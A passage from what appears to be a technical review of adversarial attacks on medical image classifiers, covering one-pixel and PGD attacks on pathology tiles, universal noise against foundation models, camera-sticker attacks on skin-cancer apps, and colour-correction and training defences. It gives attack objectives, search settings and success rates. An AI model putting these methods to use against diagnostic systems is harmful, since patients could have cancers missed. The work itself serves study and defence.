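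No published attack seems to optimise the amounts of stain in this way. Despite its name, the *H&E-adversarial network* (2022) is a method for training classifiers to ignore stain differences. The danger of a stain attack is therefore inferred from the models' sensitivity to stain, and nobody has measured how many cancers such an attack would make them miss.

The inference is reasonable but has gaps. Two constants can reproduce only part of a hospital's signature, which also includes sharpness, compression and the way the laboratory cuts the tissue. The attacker also needs to know which stain goes with which diagnosis in the classifier's training data. That may be easy to find out for public collections. In The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public archive of tumour slides, the code for a sample's source identifies both the institution and the type of cancer. If the stain is changed,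 a classifier trained on such data might switch its diagnosis to the cancer that usually came with the new stain. The attack would be weaker against a classifier trained on slides from many laboratories that each supplied every diagnosis.

### Changing a single pixel

Published attacks on tissue classifiers have made much smaller changes, and the smallest alters one pixel. A 64 by 64 tile has 4,096 pixels, each of which can take any of about 16.8 million colours, so an attacker cannot try all of the nearly 69 billion possible changes.

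*One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer* (2020) describes the first one-pixel attack on tissue images. It targeted a public IBM classifier that estimates the probability that a tile of breast tissue contains a dividing cell. Pathologists count dividing cells to judge how fast a tumour is growing. The attack worked, but it often left a bright yellow pixel in a pink and purple image. *Color-optimized one-pixel attack against digital pathology images* (Korpihalkola, Sipola and Kokkonen, 2021) then tried to make the pixel blend in.

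Their search uses differential evolution, which needs only the classifier's output. It starts with 1,500 candidate changes, each specifying a pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. The starting colours lie within 50 levels of the average of the eight surrounding pixels. To make a new candidate, the program takes the best one so far and adds half the difference between two others. It then randomly restores some of the best candidate's values, tests the result and keeps the 1,500 best candidates for the next round. With at most 20 rounds, one tile can require about 31,500 queries, far more than the 1,000 that NIST considers typical of recent black-box attacks.

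To hide a dividing cell, the search minimises

0.6 × g + 0.4 × d,

where g is the classifier's probability and d is the root-mean-square difference between the new pixel's colour and the average of its eight neighbours, on a scale from 0 to 1. The most successful pixels were brown, with red and green values around 100 and almost no blue. In the purple nucleus from the stain example, such a pixel would have a d of about 0.27. This adds 0.11 to the total, as much as a rise of 0.18 in the probability would. The search therefore still accepts a conspicuous colour if it fools the classifier well enough.

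| | Hiding a dividing cell | Inventing one |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles attacked | 1,771 | 2,849 |
| Median probability before | 0.98 | 0.00001 |
| Median probability after | 0.94 | 0.00004 |
| Best result for the attacker | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Tiles pushed past 0.5 | Between 10 and 20% | None |

In the first column, every tile started with a probability of at least 0.90, so the success rate doesn't include tiles that the classifier already got wrong. To make the classifier detect a dividing cell where there was none, Korpihalkola and colleagues gave its output a larger weight, 0.7, and the search mostly chose black pixels near other dark ones. They suggest that normal tissue is harder to pass off as a dividing cell because it is lighter and more varied. The starting probabilities also differed greatly in their distance from the 0.5 threshold. On the log-odds scale, 0.98 is 3.9 above it, while 0.00001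 is 11.5 below it.

The researchers judged by eye how well the attack was hidden and did not test it on pathologists. They also concede that matching the colour makes the attack less successful. The practical harm is harder to estimate. A pathologist's count covers many tiles, so hiding one dividing cell would rarely change a tumour's grade. To change it, an attacker would usually have to succeed on a large share of the tiles.

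Tsai, Lin and Lee (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, later tried one-pixel attacks without colour matching on dermoscopy images, chest X-rays and retinal scans, but not on tissue slides. On melanomas, the attack changed the label in 16 of 100 attempts, and 15 of the new labels were benign. This success rate is close to the rate for hiding dividing cells.

The paper's detailed results don't support the idea that colour gives the attacker an advantage, even though it reports an average success rate of 25% for colour images and 19% for greyscale ones. The rates for the seven classes of skin lesion average 32%, and the greyscale figure appears to leave out a collection of chest X-rays on which the attack succeeded 85 to 95% of the time. Including that collection would raise the greyscale average to about 37%. However, the X-ray rates are misleading because each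 X-ray could have several labels, and adding or removing any one of them counted as a success. For the skin images, any wrong label counted as a success, whereas some of the greyscale attacks had to produce the label "normal".

The studies also differed in whether it was easier to cause false alarms or hide disease. In Tsai and colleagues' attack on one set of chest X-rays, changing a single pixel switched the classification of 64% of normal images to pneumonia but never switched pneumonia to normal. Before the attack, the classifier found every case of pneumonia but recognised only 65% of the normal X-rays, so it already leaned towards pneumonia. Hiding disease was easier with the IBM classifier. These results don't show that one-pixel attacks generally favour either error.

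### Altered tiles in front of a pathologist

Spreading a faint change across the whole tile works much better than changing one pixel. Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021), in *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, trained a ResNet-18 on breast tissue to separate tiles with at least five tumour cells from tiles with none. The model reached 89% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.96. They then attacked it with PGD and flipped the label every time, even when no value could change by more than half a level out of 255, the smallest change that can alter a stored value after rounding.

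They also made one universal perturbation from the tumour tiles in the training data. When they added it to 376 new tumour tiles that the classifier had labelled correctly, the classifier missed the tumour in 319 of them (84.8%).

To find out whether the changes affected human judgement, the researchers chose 20 tumour tiles that the classifier had got right before the attack and wrong after it. A pathologist who did not know the correct labels classified the originals and the altered versions, with two copies of each to allow for ordinary inconsistency. (The paper puts the total at 40 images, though two copies of 20 pairs make 80.)

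| Tumour tiles recognised | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| First copy | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Second copy | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

The pathologist did as well on the altered tiles as on the originals, while the classifier missed the tumour in every altered tile. Few studies of attacks on medical images also test a pathologist. However, this test was small, with only one pathologist and no tumour-free tiles, so calling every tile a tumour would have scored 20 out of 20. It also measured only whether the pathologist's diagnosis changed, and a person might notice that a tile looks odd but still recognise the tumour.

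### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

The networks in these attacks were all convolutional, which build up their answer from small local patterns such as edges. A vision transformer instead divides the image into patches and learns how strongly each patch should influence the others, however far apart they are. Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) compared the two designs in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*.

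They trained a ResNet and a transformer on slides from TCGA to distinguish three types of kidney cancer, and tested them on 249 patients from Aachen. Standardising the stain colours with software beforehand did not prevent the attacks. The table gives the results for PGD. The AUROC is per patient, while the success rate is based on 450 single tiles. The success rate counts any change in the model's prediction, so it can include tiles the model had already misclassified.

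| Budget ε | ResNet, AUROC | Transformer, AUROC | ResNet, success rate | Transformer, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.960 | 0.958 | – | – |
| 0.00025 | 0.919 | 0.944 | 14.4% | 2.2% |
| 0.00075 | 0.749 | 0.908 | 34.7% | 7.3% |
| 0.0015 | 0.429 | 0.827 | 50.2% | 14.4% |
| 0.1 | – | – | 64.0% | 60.9% |

The transformer was much harder to fool at the three small budgets, and five other attacks had similar results. A bigger convolutional network with more pre-training was also easy to fool, so size and pre-training alone don't explain the transformer's advantage. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found that the transformer separated the cancer types more clearly in its internal representation and that its heat maps hardly changed under attack. They recommended transformers for large-scale use in pathology.

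The small budgets weaken that recommendation. If ε refers to the usual scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.0015 is 0.38 of a level on the 0 to 255 scale. Saving the tile as an ordinary image file would round such a change away, so the attacker would have to alter the image after the software had opened the file. At a budget of 0.1, or about 25 levels, the transformer failed almost as often as the ResNet. The researchers considered this budget less relevant because it is near the point where people notice the noise. They based that limit on one doctor's judgements of three tiles with varying amounts of noise.

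### One pattern against seven foundation models

Most pathology foundation models are now transformers, and a recent attack succeeded against several of them with a single noise pattern. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the pattern a budget of 20 levels out of 255. They optimised it on one model, UNI2-h, using 900 tiles of colorectal tissue, which took about 13 minutes. The pattern makes each tile's embedding as different as possible from the original, rather than targeting a particular wrong diagnosis, so it harms any classifier that depends on the embeddings.

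| Foundation model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h, used to make the pattern | 97.4% | 12.3% |
| Virchow2 | 97.2% | 25.5% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 96.4% | 48.7% |

Guessing among nine tissue types would give about 11% accuracy. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. The pattern also worked against two convolutional networks, reducing the accuracy of one from 92.8% to 46.9% on another set of images. An attacker could therefore use a freely downloadable model as the surrogate for a private one.

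The tiles look almost unchanged in the paper's examples, but Wang and colleagues report no test of whether pathologists would notice the change. Twenty levels is 40 times the smallest budget that Foote and colleagues needed, although Foote's attack had access to the target model. The pattern also contains small dark structures that resemble scattered nuclei. Wang and colleagues think these distract the models, which have all learned to give nuclei a lot of weight. The structures could distract a pathologist as well.

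Diagnosis depends on whole slides, and combining many tiles might have weakened the attack. To test this, the researchers made a new pattern for the image encoder of SlideChat, a model that answers questions about whole slides, and added it to every tile. Accuracy in predicting whether a breast tumour had oestrogen receptors, which helps to determine treatment, fell from 79.3% to 60.6%. Accuracy across all the slide-level tasks fell only from 54.2% to 49.1%, a much smaller effect than on single tiles.

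Virchow2 was the only model in de Jong's test whose embeddings reflected the cancer type more than the hospital, yet it lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy to a noise pattern calculated on another model. Resistance to ordinary differences between laboratories evidently does not guarantee resistance to calculated noise. A model that resists such noise may also still be vulnerable to a change of stain, which none of these noise attacks tested.

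## Coloured stickers on phone cameras: three skin-cancer apps

The published attacks on tissue classifiers all alter a digital image, so the attacker needs access to the file or the program that reads it. A phone app for checking moles may take the photograph itself, leaving the user no file to edit. Junsei Oda and Kazuhiro Takemoto of the Kyushu Institute of Technology instead stuck a transparent film with faint coloured dots over the phone's camera. Their study, *Mobile applications for skin cancer detection are vulnerable*, published in *Scientific Reports* in May 2025, reports success rates of 50 to 80% on melanoma images across three apps. The researchers believe it is the first demonstration of a real-world attack on medical apps already in use.

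The apps made many more mistakes with a sticker on the camera. It is much less certain whether the calculated arrangement of the dots caused those mistakes or any tinted film would have done the same.

### How a dot on the lens becomes a tint

A camera focused on a mole cannot also focus on a film touching its lens. Light from each point of the mole passes through the whole width of the lens, and a small dot blocks only part of it. The dot therefore shows up in the photograph as a wide, soft patch of colour with no sharp edge. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, introduced this kind of attack and described the patch with a blending formula:

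x′ = (1 − α) · x + α · γ.

Here x is the original colour of a pixel, γ is the colour of the dot as the camera records it, and α is the opacity of the patch at that pixel. The opacity is highest at the centre of the patch and decreases towards the edge.

Suppose that α is 0.2 and the dot is a strong red of 220, 40 and 60. The light-skin pixel of the earlier examples changes from 200, 150 and 130 to 204, 128 and 116, and the brown mole pixel changes from 90, 60 and 50 to 116, 56 and 52. Both become redder, and the contrast between them drops by a fifth, with the gap in their red values shrinking from 110 to 88. A sticker can thus affect a classifier through the added colour, the lost contrast or both.

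The maker of a sticker has very little to work with, because the lens blurs away fine detail. Li and colleagues found that below a certain size, a smaller printed dot produced a fainter patch but not a smaller one. They photographed printed dots through a real camera and restricted their search to patches like those. An algorithm then chose the positions and colours that maximised

L(f(x′), y) − L(f(x′), t),

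summed over many pictures of one kind of object. L is the penalty used in training, f the network, y the correct label and t the wrong label that the attacker wants. The film puts the same patches on every picture, so the result is a universal perturbation.

The researchers had white-box access to their target, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They printed stickers, attached them to a camera and filmed everyday objects from changing angles and distances. The table gives the network's predictions for 1,000 frames of each video.

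| Object and chosen wrong label | Correct | Chosen label | Another label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard as mouse | 271 | 548 | 181 |
| Keyboard as space bar | 320 | 522 | 158 |
| Street sign as guitar pick | 194 | 605 | 201 |
| Street sign as envelope | 222 | 525 | 253 |
| Coffee mug as candle | 330 | 427 | 243 |

The space bar is part of a keyboard, so that row is less impressive than the others, and 1,000 frames of one object are not nearly equivalent to 1,000 independent tests. But the network had 1,000 possible labels and still gave the chosen one about half the time. In the digital tests, where software added the patches to ImageNet pictures, the network gave the chosen labels to 0% of the pictures without patches. Li and colleagues argue that this rules out random disturbance as the explanation. Rotating or cropping a picture oddly can also make a network fail, but it would not repeatedly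 produce a label picked beforehand.

Physical limits made the attack much less effective. In the digital tests, patterns that a printer and lens could reproduce made the network label street signs as the chosen object 33% of the time, averaged over 50 targets. Without those limits, one pattern made the network label 83% of street signs "projector", but it was too opaque to pass unnoticed and needed colours too bright to print.

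### Designing a sticker without seeing inside the app

Oda and Takemoto had no access to the internals of the three apps. They trained surrogate models on a public collection of about 10,000 skin images, calculated dot patterns that fooled the surrogates, and relied on the patterns transferring to the apps. They also did not have to modify the apps' software, because the film changes the light before the app receives a picture.

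The researchers first tested the patterns digitally on networks of various designs. A pattern calculated on EfficientNet-B1, a fairly small standard network, fooled most of the other models on 83.1 to 95.0% of images, while random dots fooled them on only 15.3 to 25.4%. The design of the pattern therefore clearly mattered on these models. If the percentages include images that the models misread anyway, the random dots had even less effect than their figures suggest.

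Hirano's faint universal perturbations transferred much less well than the dots, changing an average of about 45% of skin labels on other networks. The dots probably transfer better partly because they are broader and stronger than the earlier noise, so they depend less on the details of any one network. The models in the digital tests were also trained on the same public collection, which probably helped, since Bortsova and colleagues found that attacks weaken when surrogate and target are trained on separate images. An app developer may have used different photographs, so the digital rates may overstate how well a sticker would work on a phone.

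The wrong answers in the digital tests tended towards one label, vascular lesion, which covers growths and malformations of blood vessels that are often red or purple. Colour could explain this if the patches made other lesions look redder. There are other possible explanations, since Hirano's perturbations also pushed most skin images into a couple of classes, and they were noise with no noticeable overall tint.

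### What happened on the phones

For the physical tests, the researchers displayed lesion images on a monitor and photographed the screen with and without a sticker on the phone. The most informative results come from DermoApp, which misread 33% of the melanoma images without a sticker and 83% with a sticker whose pattern was calculated on ResNet-18. Both figures include images that the app misread in both conditions. Among the 67 images it read correctly without the sticker, the sticker changed the answer for 76.1%.

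Taken together, the percentages imply a set of 100 melanoma images, which divides as follows:

| | Correct with sticker | Misread with sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without sticker | 16 | 51 |
| Misread without sticker | 1 | 32 |

This breakdown helps to rule out random instability as the explanation. The classifier in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness* gave inconsistent answers for 30% of the lesions with repeat photographs, without any tampering. Such instability should change answers in both directions. If it had affected 30% of the images on DermoApp, about ten of the 33 misread melanomas would have been classified correctly on the second attempt. Only one was, while 51 answers went from right to wrong. The sticker seems to have pushed the app away from "melanoma" fairly consistently.

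DermoApp was unreliable even without the sticker, misclassifying 33% of melanomas. The review *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma* cites studies with a similar error rate, in which phone apps classified nearly 30% of melanomas as low risk. With the sticker on, DermoApp recognised only 17 of 100 melanomas.

The samples for the other two apps are too small to support a precise rate. Without a sticker, one app read only 8 melanoma images correctly and the other 17. If a sticker changed four of the eight answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 84%. If it changed 13 of the 17, the range would be about 50 to 93%. For DermoApp, 51 of 67 gives a range of roughly 65 to 85%. The claim of 50 to 80% across all the apps is therefore based mainly on DermoApp, although the other two provide some evidence that the problem isn't limited to it.

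In all three apps, melanoma images were more vulnerable than images of ordinary moles. This is bad for patients, but it does not show that the patterns exploit anything specific to melanoma. Ordinary moles greatly outnumber melanomas in many public collections, and a network trained on such data may default to "mole" when an image differs from those it was trained on. Almost any disturbance would then make it misclassify melanomas more often than moles.

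### The calculated pattern or any tinted film?

The table of physical results compares each sticker with a bare camera. It has no row for a plain film and none for a film with random dots. If e is the share of melanomas that an app misreads in each condition, the total effect of a sticker has three parts:

e(pattern) − e(bare) = [e(film) − e(bare)] + [e(random) − e(film)] + [e(pattern) − e(random)].

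The first bracket is the effect of the film itself, which may blur the picture or add glare. The second is the effect of having coloured dots at all, and the last is the effect of calculating their positions and colours. For DermoApp the left side is 83 − 33 = 50 percentage points, but the table doesn't show how much of that comes from each bracket. The last bracket was by far the largest in the digital tests, which included random dots. But those tests added the dots in software, so they didn't measure the effect of the film, and they used different networks from the ones in the apps.

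Some patterns that transferred poorly between networks in the digital tests did about as well on the apps as those that had transferred strongly. This also makes the calculated pattern look less important, because if the stickers worked mainly through the arrangement of their dots, the better patterns should have kept at least part of their lead. The apps may have been reacting to the film, extra colour and lost contrast common to all the stickers. It is also possible that the apps' networks differ so much from the surrogates that success on one is a poor guide to success on the other, or that printing and blurring evened out the differences between patterns.

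Small samples complicate this argument too. Chance alone could make two patterns differ by about 15 percentage points with 67 images, and by almost 50 with eight. Similar results for strong and weak patterns are therefore useful evidence on DermoApp, where a gap as wide as the one between calculated and random dots in the digital tests should have been obvious, but very weak evidence on the app with eight images.

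Tests with ordinary image defects give a rough idea of how much a crude disturbance can lower accuracy. The review *From Slide to Insight* describes work by Maron and colleagues in which blur, noise, brightness changes and slight rotations lowered the accuracy of four networks from 85–88% to as low as 65–70%. The largest drop was 23 percentage points, less than half of DermoApp's drop on melanomas. This is some evidence that the calculated pattern mattered, but Maron's figures average over benign and malignant lesions, and a disturbance that makes a network favour "benign" would lower its accuracy more on melanomas alone.

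Photographing a monitor also complicates the results, because the screen's grid of red, green and blue lights can interfere with the grid of colour filters on the camera's sensor and leave coloured bands, known as moiré, across the picture. *Moiré Attack (MA)* (2021), which proposes using such bands to fool classifiers, calls them unavoidable in photographs of liquid-crystal screens. In its tests of four kinds of display and three cameras, the bands varied with the camera and its position. A sticker over the lens might soften the bands or shift the camera's focus, so it could affect a photograph of a screen differently from a photograph of skin. The automatic white balance may also respond differently to a glowing screen than to a lit arm. DermoApp's error rate without a sticker was ordinary enough to suggest that the screen did not badly impair the app, but these results don't show whether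 the sticker would work equally well on a patient.

A better experiment would adapt the shuffled control that Bortsova and colleagues used. For a sticker, this control would be a film with the same dots in new positions, which leaves the average tint almost unchanged. The researchers could also add a plain film and an evenly tinted one, then photograph real lesions several times with each film, in random order.

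If the shuffled film did as much harm as the calculated one, an attacker would need no surrogate models, and a scratched or discoloured lens protector might hide a melanoma by accident. *Skin cancer detection apps shown vulnerable to camera sticker hacks study finds*, an article in the trade magazine Managed Healthcare Executive, says that the attack requires no technical skill. That is true of putting on a finished sticker, but calculating a pattern requires someone who can train and attack neural networks. The article also notes that people commonly put transparent protective films on their phone cameras, so an extra film would attract little attention.

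### Does an untargeted attack steer the diagnosis?

Oda and Takemoto used an untargeted attack, so on an app with several labels, a success could simply mean that the app labelled a melanoma as another skin cancer.

The drift towards "vascular lesion" in the digital tests comes closer to steering, because most vascular lesions are harmless and a melanoma with that label would probably go untreated. An attacker who knew about the drift could use it, but it was a by-product of the attack, and the attacker could not have chosen a different label. An app trained on other images might drift towards a different label or not include "vascular lesion" at all.

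On DermoApp, 51 answers moved away from melanoma and one moved towards it, which is good evidence that the sticker steered the app away from detecting melanoma. The evidence that a sticker could cause false alarms is weaker. Mole images changed less often, and if a sticker mainly pushes answers towards "benign", it cannot make a harmless mole look dangerous. An attacker also cannot target one patient on a shared phone, because the sticker affects every photograph until somebody removes it.

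Targeted stickers would address both this doubt and the one about the missing controls. Researchers could calculate two dot patterns with the same overall colour and coverage, one to push answers towards melanoma and the other to push them away, and try both on the same app. A general loss of picture quality would move the answers in the same direction both times. If the stickers moved them in opposite directions, as the videos of keyboards and street signs suggest is possible, the cause would have to be the arrangement of the dots.

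### Altering the scene instead of the lens

An attacker can also change what is in front of the camera without tampering with the camera itself. David Kügler and co-authors (2019) built a dataset to test such attacks in *Physical Attacks in Dermoscopy*. They altered the scene in front of the dermatoscope, the instrument used to examine skin, and reported a mean accuracy loss of 31%.

That figure is not directly comparable with DermoApp's results, because a loss of accuracy includes both missed cancers and false alarms, while the rise from 33 to 83% concerns only melanomas. Kügler's experiment has the advantage that the alteration passed through the optics of a medical instrument, whereas the sticker tests used a phone to photograph a screen.

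The two methods suit different attackers. An object in front of a dermatoscope lies close to the plane of focus, so it can add sharp edges and fine detail to the image, which a dot on the lens cannot do. That sharpness also makes it easier for a clinician to notice, and the attacker must either be present when somebody takes the picture or have prepared the skin or the instrument beforehand. A lens sticker produces only soft patches, which Li and colleagues thought most people would dismiss as dust on the camera, and it keeps working after the attacker has left.

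## Making classifiers less sensitive to colour changes

A warm lamp, a heavier stain and a sticker on the lens all change an image before it reaches the classifier. Developers can correct the colours of every incoming image, or they can change the training by adding randomly recoloured images, a penalty for relying on stain colour, or adversarial examples. Most published tests of the colour methods measure how well a classifier performs despite ordinary differences between clinics, so they give only indirect evidence about resistance to attacks.

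### Correcting the colour of the light

Colour constancy means estimating the colour of the light in a picture and removing it. The simplest version, the grey-world method, assumes that the colours of a scene average out to grey and attributes any tint in the average to the lamp. It divides every red value by the picture's mean red, and does the same for green and blue. If a lamp multiplies every value x in one channel by the same gain g, the mean grows by g too, and the division cancels it:

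g·x / mean(g·x) = x / mean(x).

In this example, half of the picture is light skin (200, 150, 130) and half is brown mole (90, 60, 50), so the mean red, green and blue values are 145, 105 and 90. The table gives the corrected values after three changes. The warm lamp multiplies red by 1.1 and blue by 0.9. The change in the last row spreads the reddish patch from the earlier sticker example evenly over the whole picture.

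| Change | Skin after correction | Mole after correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.379, 1.429, 1.444 | 0.621, 0.571, 0.556 |
| Warm lamp | 1.379, 1.429, 1.444 | 0.621, 0.571, 0.556 |
| 30% more red in the mole only | 1.262, 1.429, 1.444 | 0.738, 0.571, 0.556 |
| Reddish patch from a sticker | 1.275, 1.391, 1.381 | 0.725, 0.609, 0.619 |

The correction completely removes the lamp's effect, but not the local tint. The skin originally had 2.22 times as much red as the mole and now has 1.71 times as much, and dividing both red values by the same number cannot restore the original ratio. The correction even makes the skin look less red, although the attacker never altered the skin. No gain can undo the sticker's effect either, because the sticker adds its own colour and weakens the contrast. More advanced methods can have the same limit. In *Approaching the Computational Color Constancy as a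 Classification Problem through Deep Learning*, Oh and Kim (2016) trained a network to estimate the light and state that their method assumes uniform illumination.

Dermoscopy researchers often use a variant called Shades of Gray, which *Supervised Saliency Map Driven Segmentation of the Lesions in Dermoscopic Images* (2017) applies to pictures from different devices. Leaving out a scaling constant, it estimates the light in each channel as

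e = (mean(xᵖ))^(1/p).

*Optimizing vitiligo diagnosis with ResNet and Swin transformer deep learning models* explains that p = 1 gives the grey-world method and an infinite p gives the brightest value in the channel. It uses p = 6, which gives bright pixels most of the weight. In the example, reddening the mole raises the grey-world estimate for red by 9%, but the estimate with p = 6 by only 0.5%. Correction with p = 6 therefore keeps the skin's proper colour but leaves the mole too red. *Ensemble Method of Convolutional Neural Networks with Directed Acyclic Graph* describes another variant, which divides the picture into patches and then averages their mean colours.

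Colour constancy should neutralise a simple change of colour balance if few values have reached the maximum of 255. It only partly cancels the CIELUV shifts in DeGrave's audit, which tinted moles more than skin. A gradient attack that moves each value by one or two steps barely changes the channel means, so the correction does not remove it. An attacker can also exploit the correction by placing a blue cloth at the edge of the frame, which raises the mean blue value and causes the grey-world method to make the mole yellower.

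Colour constancy has a large measured benefit in ordinary use, at least for an older kind of classifier. Barata, Celebi and Marques (2015), in *Improving Dermoscopy Image Classification Using Color Constancy*, tested four colour constancy algorithms on dermoscopy images from several sources. For a classifier that used only colour histograms as features, correction raised sensitivity from 71.0% to 79.7% and specificity from 55.2% to 76%. The correction needs only a few sums per image.

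### Replacing the colours of the stains

Pathology has its own version of this correction, stain normalisation. The widely used Macenko method estimates the colours H and E of the two dyes on a slide and replaces them with those of a reference slide:

OD′ = h · H(reference) + e · E(reference).

The amounts of stain at each pixel, h and e, carry over from the original. Many implementations also rescale them so that the highest amounts match those of the reference. With rescaling, 30% more haematoxylin across the whole slide cancels out, as the warm lamp did. But if software rescales each tile separately, a tile full of nuclei that are dark because of cancer may look ordinary.

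*Staining Invariant Features for Improving Generalization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* cites a study of colorectal tissue in which normalisation improved accuracy by more than 20%. It also lists two drawbacks: the results depend on the choice of reference slide, and normalising a batch of images can take up to 30 minutes.

The benefit also varies with the training data. Khan and colleagues tested classifiers that find breast cancer in lymph nodes. They trained each classifier on slides from one of five Dutch hospitals and tested it on slides from the other four. Macenko normalisation raised the average accuracy from 62.4% to 73.3%. Accuracy rose from 53.8% to 85.9% for one training hospital but fell from 65.9% to 62.4% for another.

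### Does the correction remove evidence?

Colour constancy can erase a sign of disease. If one mole fills the frame with uniform brown (90, 60, 50) and another fills it with uniform dark blue (50, 80, 90), the grey-world method turns both into the same colour (1, 1, 1), although a dermatologist might find only the blue one alarming. *A comprehensive study of skin lesion segmentation and classification* warns that normalisation may suppress meaningful pigmentation, and recommends preserving the relative colours within a lesion and checking the effect on diagnosis. Converting every picture to greyscale would remove colour altogether, and a developer who did this could expect to lose accuracy, because colour features alone outperformed texture features alone in older melanoma detectors with hand-designed features.

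The experiments so far suggest that removing a colour cast helps more than it harms. The classifier in Barata and colleagues' test used only colour, so its results should have got worse if correction had removed more evidence than interference. Correction seems to help doctors too. In *Impact of artificial intelligence based color constancy*, three dermatologists assessed dermoscopy images with and without correction by a network called DermoCC-GAN. They rated the corrected images as better overall and classified lesions in them more accurately, with an accuracy of at most 74.67% on six classes.

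Three dermatologists are a small sample, and an overall average could hide a loss on a rare kind of lesion. If colour correction made blue melanomas harder to detect but helped with the much more common brown ones, overall sensitivity might still rise. Developers should therefore report results separately for lesions whose diagnosis depends on colour. The diagnostic value of colour is a good reason to reject greyscale, but a weak reason to keep a colour cast that would be absent from a second photograph of the same mole.

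### Training on random colours

Instead of correcting the colours, a developer can vary them during training. Each time an image comes up, software recolours it at random and keeps the label. A colour that changes from one showing to the next no longer predicts the label, so relying on it stops reducing the penalty. With T for a recolouring drawn at random from a permitted set C, training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average penalty:

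min over θ of E[ L(f(T(x); θ), y) ].

An attacker is interested in the worst recolouring, so a defence against attack would minimise

min over θ of E[ max over T in C of L(f(T(x); θ), y) ].

A classifier's average loss over the permitted tints can be much lower than its worst loss. Suppose a classifier gives a melanoma a malignant probability of 0.9 under 95% of the permitted tints and 0.1 under the other 5%. Its average cross-entropy is only 0.95 × 0.11 + 0.05 × 2.30 = 0.22, but its worst is 2.30. An attacker who tried tints at random would have a 64% chance of finding a harmful one within 20 attempts and a 99% chance within 100. This helps explain why the colour-shifted training in Hosseini and Poovendran's experiment still left 23% of correct answers open to attack.

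The range of colour changes allowed in training also needs to be chosen carefully. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tests networks with random hue shifts of up to half the colour wheel in either direction and with saturation multiplied by 0.1 to 1.9. Training a skin classifier on such shifts would teach it to treat brown and blue moles as equivalent. Khan and colleagues limited hue changes to 10% and saturation changes to 30%. *Data-Driven Color Augmentation Techniques for Deep Skin Image Analysis* (2017) takes a more principled approach, using the output of colour constancy algorithms on the training images to guide the recolouring. It is sensible to limit the changes to lighting that has already occurred in clinics, although an image collection with little variety in lighting will produce too narrow a range.

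In pathology, random recolouring has often worked better than normalisation. The table combines Khan and colleagues' results on lymph nodes with those of *H&E-adversarial network* on colon and prostate tissue. All the figures are for images from hospitals or collections that supplied no training images. The κ score measures agreement with the pathologists' labels, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

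| Training method | Lymph nodes, accuracy | Colon, κ | Prostate, κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No colour defence | 62.4% | 0.424 | 0.052 |
| Stain normalisation | 73.3% | 0.492 | 0.271 |
| Random recolouring | 85.5% | 0.488 | 0.418 |
| Random changes to the stain colours | – | 0.498 | 0.312 |
| Penalty for recognising the source | – | 0.497 | 0.390 |
| Penalty for recognising the stain | – | 0.532 | 0.474 |
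| MorphGen | 95.4% | – | – |

Without a defence, the prostate classifier did little better than chance on unfamiliar slides, although it scored 0.712 on slides from its own sources. Combining normalisation with random recolouring gave 82.4% on lymph nodes, slightly less than recolouring alone. The lymph-node figure for recolouring probably overstates its benefit, because Khan and colleagues also rotated and rescaled the images and added noise.

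Randomly recolouring the training images adds almost no computation to training and none to diagnosis. It should help against colour changes caused by lamps, camera settings and restaining, as long as they fall within the chosen range. It does not prepare a network for pixel noise calculated to mislead it, and recolouring the whole image does not imitate a tint confined to the mole.

### Penalising knowledge of the stain

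Random recolouring teaches a classifier only indirectly that colour is unreliable. *H&E-adversarial network* adds an explicit penalty. Its shared layers turn each tile into a list of features, which feeds two branches. One branch classifies the tissue, and the other, the regressor, estimates the six numbers that describe the colours of haematoxylin and eosin on that tile.

Training improves the regressor in the usual way but changes the shared layers so as to make its estimates worse. A gradient reversal layer between the two does this by multiplying the regressor's gradient by a negative number. With μ for the step size and λ for the weight of the stain penalty, each update of the shared parameters is

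θ ← θ − μ · (∂L(class)/∂θ − λ · ∂L(stain)/∂θ).

The first term moves the features towards the correct diagnosis, and the second removes information that would reveal the stain. Ideally, the trained features separate cancer from normal tissue but contain no information about the stain that the regressor can use.

An older method applies the same reversal to a branch that predicts the source of the tile. The source is a crude substitute for the stain, because a hospital may stain its slides in several ways or in the same way as another hospital. Predicting the stain gave better results on both kinds of tissue, averaged over ten training runs. It also did not reduce performance on slides from the original sources, where κ rose from 0.644 to 0.661 for colon and from 0.712 to 0.725 for prostate. Predicting the stain requires a stain estimate for every training tile and a second branch, which the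 developer can remove after training.

Whether this would stop a restaining attack depends on what the attacker changes. The regressor estimates the colours of the dyes, H and E, not their amounts, h and e, so the features can still encode how dark a nucleus is, which is a sign of cancer. But multiplying h by a constant across the slide also leaves the dye colours unchanged, so the penalty does not directly protect against the two-number attack based on the stain model. The regressor's failure is also only weak evidence that the features no longer contain stain information, since a more powerful regressor might still recover it.

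MorphGen, a method developed by Khan and colleagues, reduces the influence of colour by training the network to favour the shape and arrangement of nuclei. The network receives each tile together with a mask that marks its nuclei and contains no stain colour. Training brings the network's representations of the tile and its mask closer together and pushes those of other tiles away. On slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, MorphGen's lead over random recolouring shrank from about 10 percentage points to about 6. MorphGen also had the highest accuracy of the methods tested under PGD with changes of up to 2 levels out of 255. It needs accurate nuclear masks for the training slides and a lot of memory, and Khan and colleagues have tried it only on two-class problems.

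### Adversarial training on skin images

Adversarial training is the standard defence against gradient attacks. It has the same min-max form as training on the worst recolouring, but the inner step searches over small changes to individual pixel values:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ].

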